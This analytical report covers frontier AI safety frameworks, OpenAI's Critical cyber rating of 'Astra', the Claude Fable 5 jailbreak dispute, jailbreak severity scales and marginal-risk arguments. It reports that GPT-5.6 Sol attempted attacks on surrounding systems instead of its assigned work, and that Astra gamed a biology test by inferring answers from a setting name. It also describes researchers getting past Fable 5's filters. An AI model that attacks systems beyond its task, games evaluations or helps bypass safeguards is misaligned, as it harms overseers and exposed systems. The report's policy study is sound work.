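On 1 September, OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was doubtful evidence, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled. On OpenAI's replacement test of 20 newer flaws, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

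The strongest evidence came from the experts' trials on real products. Astra broke out of the browser. It also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

This evidence fits some parts of the threshold better than others. It clearly shows functional zero-day exploits, written without human direction, against hardened software. But the published expert trials describe two targets, which count as "many" only on a generous reading, and OpenAI did not break down the exploits by severity. Irregular used Astra to find unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

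OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is also looser than the threshold itself. According to the summary, Astra can exploit flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording omits the severity levels and the word "critical", and it permits occasional human intervention. The framework allows for "holistic judgment", so OpenAI didn't need to show that Astra met every part of the threshold. In this case that judgment made the rating stricter, but it could as easily have made it more lenient, since a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's result and the missing severity levels.

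Astra went on general release on 3 September with its most sensitive abilities restricted. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical as well, and AISI's Zero Energy results support both ratings.

A higher rating at one company doesn't necessarily mean a stricter response than at another. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "Critical", and released it to the public within four weeks of issuing a warning. Anthropic had no cyber rating to give Mythos Preview but withheld the model.

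### How the definitions changed

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, with four levels from Low to Critical. It scored models after taking safeguards into account, and only models that scored Medium or below could be released. The 2025 version rates a model's ability without safeguards and then judges separately whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

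"Critical" therefore means different things in the two versions. In 2023, a model that still scored Critical after safeguards could not even be developed further. Since 2025, a model rated Critical can be on general release. The change is smaller than it looks, because good enough safeguards could also have lowered a very capable model's score under the old system. Judging capability separately from safeguards also lets readers see how much depends on the safeguards.

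Another change is harder to explain as clarification. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical in biology if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. The 2025 text drops this condition, so a model that could guide a complete beginner through creating a known pathogen is High unless it meets one of the remaining Critical conditions. OpenAI made this change three months before it first treated a system as High in biology.

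Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its thresholds. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research into two, according to its published version history. In mid-May, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded a broader group.

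The largest revision was version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented it as reinforcing what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent. Under the May 2025 rules, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 puts the thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry and lists Anthropic's own planned measures in a separate column. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had this arrangement in August 2026.

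OpenAI's 2026 revisions to its safety frameworks are unfinished. OpenAI (2026) kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is now rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working on a framework to codify this. None of the safety posts that OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November announced a new *Preparedness Framework*.

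### Learning or loosening

Companies say they revise their thresholds because the old ones turn out to work badly. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the necessary protections alone. The ambiguity is real, and nobody in 2023 could have known that models would spend so long at a stage where testers can neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability.

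The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap that a capability threshold could not have closed. OpenAI had not designated the model involved as Critical. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to test whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A framework that ranks models only by capability would have put the stricter controls on the better-behaved model. OpenAI now monitors training and evaluations that involve tool use for any model at least as capable as Sol, which is more than the 2025 text required.

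Better tests are further evidence of learning. OpenAI retired two cyber tests because models had saturated them. It also dropped a biology test after finding that some versions of Astra had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting. The final model scored zero on that test, so a company that only wanted lower ratings could have kept it.

Critics can reply that the commitments became weaker just as they were about to constrain the company. Anthropic narrowed the security standard about a week before it had to meet that standard. It released Version 3.0 after two years of presenting its thresholds as binding on itself, and less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintains its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed. Its handling of Mythos Preview is consistent with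 that claim, but this caution was voluntary and doesn't replace a promise that outsiders could hold it to.

The case against OpenAI rests mostly on two sentences in its 2025 framework. In one, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the other, it says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. When OpenAI faced this situation with Astra, it slowed development and paused the parts that fell short of its new controls, but continued other training and testing. It released the model under the 2025 text.

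OpenAI would argue that it specified the safeguards in its August and September announcements, and that the duty to halt ends once they are specified. That is a fair reading of the first sentence, although it is unclear whether the duty had begun on 7 August, when the company had only concluded that Astra might be Critical. The argument doesn't help with the second sentence, because the update had not arrived by the time of release. OpenAI therefore chose the standard for its first Critical model while preparing to release it.

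Staffing is weaker evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

One way to tell whether a revision reflects learning or a loosening of the rules is to check what it changed for models the company already had or expected soon. Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes added a duty, though for models that were still some way off. The narrower security standard removed a duty that was due to take effect within days. OpenAI's monitoring rules added a large and immediate burden. Moving Anthropic's thresholds into a table of recommendations removed a constraint on every later model.

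On this test, both readings are partly right. The companies have become better at measuring abilities and quicker to add safeguards when in doubt, but they have also weakened or reinterpreted the promises that would have forced them to stop. The break-even calculation suggests why: an extra monitor costs a fraction of a company's computing budget, while a halt could make the company lose its place in the market.

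## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, after researchers got past some of its safeguards. Anthropic then found that much weaker models could produce the same results. AI companies had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. Anthropic drafted a severity scale in response, but the scale depends on the same judgement that the company and the government had disagreed about.

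### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers inside and outside the company spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. They found none, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

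Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a narrower way past the filters. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

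The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to one new filter for the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

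The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Even so, someone who made 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99% of them would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This matters little if the help that gets through is harmless, as Anthropic argues it was. The new filter also blocks innocent requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

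### What the model produced

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

That is Anthropic's description. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has given technical advice on an international export-control agreement, read the report and described its contents more mildly. She said the researchers had given three Claude models open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers eventually got it to write scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. (Anthropic gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her, according to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).)

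Both descriptions could be accurate. A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw, so a defender might call it a patch test while someone else calls it an attack demonstration. Security researchers use "proof of concept" loosely enough to cover both. Neither description suggests that the model attacked anyone's system or found a previously unknown flaw.

### Three judgements of one finding

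Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. Sources told Axios that the bypass gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said other models were not such a threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". CyberScoop reported that officials also reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

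Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

Dozens of cybersecurity experts took a similar view in an open letter on Monday 15 June, calling on the administration to "Free Fable". They doubted that the findings counted as offensive capabilities and said other models could reproduce them. But they disagreed with Anthropic about how exceptional the underlying model was. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, which is closer to the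 government's view.

| | US officials | Anthropic | Signatories of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the underlying model exceptional? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the bypass reach exceptional abilities? | Yes | No | No |
| How serious was the bypass? | A national security threat | Minor | Possibly not offensive at all |
| Preferred response | Withdraw the model | Add a filter | Lift the controls |

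The evidence on Mythos Preview, the earlier model in the same line, gives some support to both positions. The model was far ahead of older models at writing exploits, but Epoch AI considered its advantage at finding flaws uncertain. Amazon's report was mostly about finding flaws, the ability where the case for Mythos being exceptional was weakest.

### The disputed meaning of uplift

The two sides disagreed about what to count as the uplift from a jailbreak. Anthropic counted what the researchers had obtained and compared it with what other models could provide. Officials seem to have counted what the model could do without its filters, even if the researchers had not obtained it.

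The officials' concern has some merit because the researchers tested the model on code with known flaws. Using such code is responsible, but weaker models are more likely to find those flaws too, so the test is a poor way to reveal an ability that only Mythos has. The same bypass might have worked on unfamiliar code, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that weaker models would miss. To settle the question, someone would have to try the technique on recently discovered flaws that other models had failed to find.

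Anthropic's comparison also has weaknesses. The company ran it on its own behalf, and its announcement doesn't report how many attempts each model needed. That number matters because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries, among forty false alarms, is a poor substitute for one that finds it every time. But the experts' letter gives the claim some independent support, and the officials quoted in the press did not dispute it.

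The more often people find minor bypasses in otherwise secure models, the less alarming one should be. Suppose officials at first thought there was a 5% chance that outsiders could reach Mythos 5's full abilities through Fable 5. Suppose also that researchers would find a minor bypass within days 90% of the time if such a route existed, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Amazon's report should then have raised officials' estimate only to about 7%. An official might reasonably consider 7% too high, but then 5% was probably too high as well. Yet the government did not object when Anthropic told it about the release in advance, according to a source close to the company.

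Minor bypasses are also unavoidable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government that withdrew a model after any successful bypass would therefore eventually withdraw every model covered by its rule. Officials limited their rule to models at or above the Mythos level, but they still needed a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one.

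Neither account of the danger fully explains the settlement. A filter against one technique should not have removed a danger that came from everything Mythos 5 can do. But if the danger was only that technique, the government could have asked for a filter without also cutting off Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

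Anthropic's response may have mattered as much as the severity of the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No published rule had required such approval. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions on AI models may be justified, criticised the administration for acting without clear rules or consistent standards.

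### Bypassing a filter that blocks harmless requests

Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor also depends on how it designed the filters. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Such a margin blocks a lot of legitimate work because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 harmless requests for each attempt it stops. Security workers complained about this on launch day, and the open letter mentions that the filters became a source of jokes. Moussouris argued that removing the ability described in Amazon's report would make the model worse at repairing software. The rise in false alarms after Anthropic added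 the new filter suggests she was at least partly right.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something in the safety margin, or sometimes something ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviors. The company classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

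Its more detailed list of what the filters should block makes that classification harder to assess. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system.
- High-risk dual use is work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a network.
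- Low-risk dual use is mostly defensive, such as scanning public systems.
- Benign use includes debugging and installing updates.

Fable 5's filters are meant to block the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block a large share of the low-risk group as a precaution.

Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models would not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. A filter can't check this directly, because nobody knows whether another model would find a flaw until someone tries that model. The filter presumably has to rely on clues, such as how complex the code is.

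Developing exploits is in the high-risk group, with no such exception for what other models can do. If the code in Amazon's report was an exploit, the researchers got Fable 5 to do something that Anthropic means to block, and the jailbreak went beyond the safety margin. If the code only demonstrated the flaw, Anthropic's description of it as routine defensive work is fair. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic draw this distinction between exploits and demonstrations in their research, so the company has a reasonable basis for its position. But an outsider can't check which description fits without seeing the code.

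### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July. It had worked on the draft with Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes, adds the scores, and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
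|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
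| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak might take a very skilled prompter to reproduce and still give an experienced hacker nothing new.

The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 30 flaws, but only three are real and only an expert can tell which. A non-expert attacker gets little from the list, and an expert still has to do much of the work, so the score should be lower than if all 30 were real.

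If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, or Informational, without scoring the other axes. Without this rule, a public prompt that worked at the first attempt could score points on those axes even if it only unlocked textbook material. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rates a database attack taken from common tutorials CJS-0, while it rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks CJS-4.

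Under this rule, a technique's rating can depend heavily on whether it gives attackers no gain or a small one. Suppose a technique is public, easy to use and works on many kinds of task. It gets the lowest level if the assessor decides that it gives attackers nothing new, but if it saves them even a little time, its points for breadth, ease and discoverability also count, and it could be rated much higher. Assessors will often find this the hardest distinction to make, because almost any help saves somebody some time.

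Two assessors could rate the Amazon report very differently. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so capability gain would be zero and the finding that took two models offline would be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that the bypass opened a path to Mythos-level hacking might score capability gain at 4. Using the scale would have made clear that they disagreed about capability gain, but it would not have settled which score was right. It would also have taken time, because someone has to run the other models, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes.

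Anthropic drafted its scale during the dispute, so the scale's support for the company's position is weak evidence. The comparison with existing tools is still reasonable to include, as it is in biosecurity uplift trials.

### Levels that can only go up

The sum gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They may need to raise it because addition can hide an extreme score on one axis. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might be a technique that only a trusted researcher knows, which gets the model to find a single devastating flaw in software that runs on millions of machines. The second might give slight help with a few tasks.

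Anthropic says a single output can justify a higher rating if it is severe enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. Assessors can also raise the level if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes considerably worse when combined with others.

The rule against lowering a level is useful when the company that built the model is also the assessor, because the company can't use its discretion to reduce an embarrassing score. It can still keep the total down by giving low scores on the axes. The rule also prevents assessors from lowering a level that is too high. For example, a public prompt that works on dozens of tasks but saves a hacker only a few minutes on each could get a high total. An assessor who thought that result was absurd could correct it only by going back and changing one of the axis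 scores.

None of the axes records whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, so an assessor who wanted the CJS level to reflect active attacks would have to use discretion to raise it. CVSS base scores have a similar gap, which CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fills. Anthropic does take active use into account in its planned response. Its example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banking systems, and the company says it would start deploying preliminary measures in that case as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

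### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, to illustrate how a jailbreak's level can change. The flaw was in Log4j, a tool that many programs use to record events, and it let attackers remotely run their own code on other people's machines. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, and it received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

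In the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of machines, so its capability gain is well above zero, and the assessor then scores the other axes.

In another version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing. Capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both versions, and only the other tools have changed.

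The flaw's CVSS base score would be the same in both versions, because it does not depend on what other tools can do. A company that still runs an unpatched copy of Log4j is as exposed as it would have been in 2021, so a score of 10 is still useful to it. The drop to CJS-0 is more useful to someone deciding whether to withdraw an AI model, because withdrawing it would not take anything away from attackers.

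The example is less convincing as a guide to rating a technique. A technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might also get it to find an equally serious flaw that nobody knows about. An assessor who had seen only the Log4Shell result would rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and might leave it unfixed. Amazon's report posed the same problem, since it also used known flaws. The zero rule ends the scoring before the assessor gets to the breadth axis, which should otherwise help by requiring the assessor to consider what else the technique works on. Assessors could avoid this problem by trying each new technique on a private set of recent, difficult flaws before scoring capability gain.

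### Comparison with CVSS, Microsoft's classes and 0DIN's score

Anthropic cites CVSS as a model, and its rule for jailbreaks with no capability gain resembles the CVSS rule for flaws with no impact. However, people can use the optional CVSS metrics to raise or lower a score, while they can only raise a CJS level.

Microsoft's severity classes for AI flaws, published in 2023, instead sort flaws by what an attacker does, such as manipulating a single response, altering the model itself, or extracting private information from it. The severity of a manipulated response depends on how the product uses it. An assistant that can send emails from a victim's account could therefore have a more serious flaw than a chatbot that only displays text to the person who typed the prompt, even if both run on the same model. The classes suit a company deciding which product to repair first, but they are less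 suited to the Fable 5 dispute, because the supposed danger there was the text of the answer and the person reading it was the attacker.

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, also scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × output)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works, and the last reflects how dangerous the output is. If a technique known to work on models from one of five vendors turns out to work on models from all five, the vendor term rises from 0.2 to 1, which adds 2 points to the score before counting the additional models.

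The same discovery could lower the rating under Anthropic's draft. If attackers can get the same help from five companies' models, a jailbreak of any one model adds less to what they can already do with available tools. Each approach suits a different decision. A high 0DIN score is appropriate for a technique that works on every company's models, because it needs an industry-wide response. But withdrawing one of those models would achieve little while the other four were available, and a low rating for capability gain reflects that.

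| | CVSS base score | 0DIN score | Anthropic's draft CJS scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A software flaw | A jailbreak technique | A jailbreak technique |
| Effect if other models offer the same help | None | Higher, if the technique works on them | Lower |
| Role of deployment | Left to optional metrics | None in the formula | No separate axis |

### Criticisms of the draft

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak might make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing, but the same jailbreak could do enormous damage if the model controlled a company's servers. The newsletter recommends that a scale consider what systems the model can reach, what data it can see and what it can do without approval.

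This gap is serious for companies that build products on Fable 5, but it matters less for the decision the government had to make, because an attacker who wants help with hacking can use the ordinary public version and supply the target. Anthropic could keep the CJS level as a rating of the jailbreak and let each customer adjust it for their own systems, as CVSS does with its environmental metrics. The newsletter predicts that most organisations wouldn't bother, and many CVSS users do ignore the optional metrics.

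Resilient Cyber also questions copying CVSS at a time when the US government is relying on it less. A recent directive from CISA replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with the decision trees of SSVC. A decision tree might also suit jailbreaks better. An assessor could ask whether weaker models provide the same help, whether the technique works on unfamiliar targets and whether anyone is using it. The answers would lead to a response such as monitoring, adding a filter or suspending access. Officials and companies would still disagree about some answers, but they wouldn't have to agree on what a sum of four scores meant.

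Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but says such methods are useful for communicating approximate severity. That is a good defence of a scale with five broad levels, and a better one than CVSS has for its decimal scores. The defence is weaker when assessors can't agree whether a jailbreak belongs at the bottom of the scale or near the top. The company has asked for criticism and opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

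Outside testers have disagreed with developers about severity before. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes such disagreements from experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. The developers listen to FAR.AI's findings, but they dispute how severe the problems are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale might shorten such disputes by requiring each side to score each axis, though the developer would still make the final decision.

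### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a wider industry group of AI developers, took up the idea and proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

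The Forum is a natural place for a common scale because its members already exchange information about jailbreaks. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. When one company passes on a technique it rates as severe, the others can respond faster if they know what the rating means. They may still need to rescore it for their own models, since a technique that unlocks expert-level hacking in one model might unlock very little in a weaker one.

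Any scale based on capability gain also needs an agreed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. Without a common baseline, two companies using the Forum's criteria could rate the same jailbreak differently if one measures the gain over a search engine and the other over the best model anyone can download.

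## Whether danger is measured against a fixed level or against what is already available

A developer can judge a model against a fixed level of ability, such as OpenAI's High threshold, or against what people could already do without the model. The second method measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. The two methods often give different results, because a model can be very capable and still add little to what its competitors offer.

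### The marginal argument

People who think a capable model is safe to release often argue as follows:

1. A release matters only through the difference it makes.
2. If others already offer an ability, another model that has it makes little difference.
3. Others already offer this ability.
4. Therefore, the ability should not count as dangerous.

Reflection AI reasoned partly in this way when it rated its Beam model's biological risk as "Limited".

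Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because an ability can be dangerous even when this release of it adds little danger. If ten shops in a town sell explosives to anyone who asks, an eleventh adds little to the risk of a bombing, but explosives are still dangerous. This matters because a developer who decides that an ability isn't dangerous may also stop filtering and monitoring its use.

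### The debate about open-weight models

The argument became prominent in 2023 and 2024, as researchers and officials debated whether developers should release open-weight models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urged developers to look for safer ways to get the benefits of openness, because they could not undo any harm after a release. Other researchers asked how much of that harm open models would add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technology.

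*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into six steps. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how hard the added risk is to defend against, and the remaining uncertainties. Only one of seven earlier studies of misuse covered all six steps adequately.

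Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps, and their results show that marginal analysis can count against a release as well as for it. They concluded that using open models to find software flaws added little risk, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models let non-experts make much more easily than Photoshop had.

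The conclusion about software flaws was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find flaws, and they assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so someone would have to redo the analysis.

In July 2024, NTIA (2024), a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated in marginal terms. But NTIA had warned that marginal analysis does not mean that "it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

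### Five small steps

The claim that a release matters only through the difference it makes, though it sounds almost true by definition, causes problems when several developers rely on it, because each one treats the others' releases as given.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task without AI. Five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by four percentage points. Under a marginal rule, a model is dangerous if it raises the success rate by at least five points over the best option already available. Under a fixed rule, it is dangerous if at least 20% of novices succeed with it.

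| Model | Success rate | Gain over best existing option | Gain over no AI | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | +4 points | +4 points | Safe | Safe |
| B | 18% | +4 points | +8 points | Safe | Safe |
| C | 22% | +4 points | +12 points | Safe | Dangerous |
| D | 26% | +4 points | +16 points | Safe | Dangerous |
| E | 30% | +4 points | +20 points | Safe | Dangerous |

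Each company can truthfully report that its model added only four percentage points, so none breaks the marginal rule, but 1,000 attempts now produce 300 successes instead of 100. If the companies measured ratios, the later releases would look even safer, because model A multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and model E by only 1.15.

If Company C held its model back, model D would add eight points to the best available option, and the marginal rule would flag it. Releasing C's model makes D's look like a small step, an effect that C's own comparison leaves out. C would therefore be only partly right to reply that holding back would achieve nothing because D and E would release their models anyway.

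Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any clear jump. The baseline can also rise quickly. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

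### What "already available" leaves out

The marginal argument also assumes that a second source of an ability makes little difference. Whether this is true depends on how good the first source is, because two models with the same ability can differ greatly in reliability, cost, safeguards and ease of use.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code on private machines, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. If each attempt costs $5, 367 attempts cost $1,835, while a model that succeeds at the first attempt costs $5. A checklist of abilities might treat the two models as equal, but the more reliable one would be useful to many more attackers.

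Safeguards make an ability only partly available. According to the November 2025 update, sophisticated attackers get past models' safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. With a closed model, each attempt gives the company a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. The company can also improve its filters later or withdraw the model, but a developer can't do either for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. An open-weight release can therefore add a lot of risk even if a closed model with the same abilities is already on sale. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that analysts should test how well the closed model's safeguards work before assuming that they reduce its risk.

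Developers also often lack good evidence about what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It also argues that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm an open-weight model will eventually do, because people can train it further and weaken its safeguards. It proposes deciding in advance which later changes would trigger a new comparison.

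### The case against a fixed level

A fixed level avoids these problems, but its main drawback is that it can keep an ability blocked when doing so no longer protects anyone. Suppose a company blocks its model from finding a kind of software flaw that free tools now find easily. Attackers can still use those tools, but the company's customers lose a convenient way to find and fix the flaws in their own code.

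Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify letting Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can also find. It cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that bans on whole topics block legitimate defenders, while attackers can get around them by disguising what they want. They recommend weighing how much a response would contribute to an attack against how much it would help defenders. They also want companies to consider a request's technical complexity, because help with simple tasks may add little to what an internet search provides.

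However, if an ability is so easy to find elsewhere that blocking it doesn't hinder attackers, defenders can usually find it elsewhere too, which weakens this case against fixed levels. Anyone who counts only the marginal risk of a release should also count only its marginal benefit, as NTIA did. The case is strongest where defenders have fewer choices than attackers. For example, a hospital's security team might be allowed to use only one company's models, while a criminal can use any model.

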